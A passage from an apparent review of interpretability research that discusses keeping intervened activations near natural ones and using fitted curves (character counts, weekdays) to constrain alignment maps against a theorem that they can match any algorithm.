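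Grant and colleagues propose training alignment maps with an added penalty that keeps the activations after a swap close to those the model produces naturally. This should make harmful departures less likely, though it can't rule them out.

This objection applies to some of the experiments on curves more than others. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the character count in the activation, so their altered states probably stayed close to natural ones. Engels and colleagues set everything outside the circle to its average and sometimes used a radius of 0 or 2, which real weekdays wouldn't have. Feucht and colleagues used the most extreme change, a tenfold radius, but they based their main conclusion on copying states from real prompts.

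Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting curves to natural activations would also help with the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, which shows that an unrestricted alignment map can match a network to any algorithm for its task. Such a map could stay close to natural activations and still contain the whole algorithm itself, because to produce the answer "no" it could use an activation right beside one from an ordinary "no" input. A stricter requirement is that the activation for a new value must lie where the curve puts that value. If a researcher fixes the curve using some values and then intervenes with others, such as a character count left out of the fitting, the map cannot be adjusted afterward to give a convenient activation.
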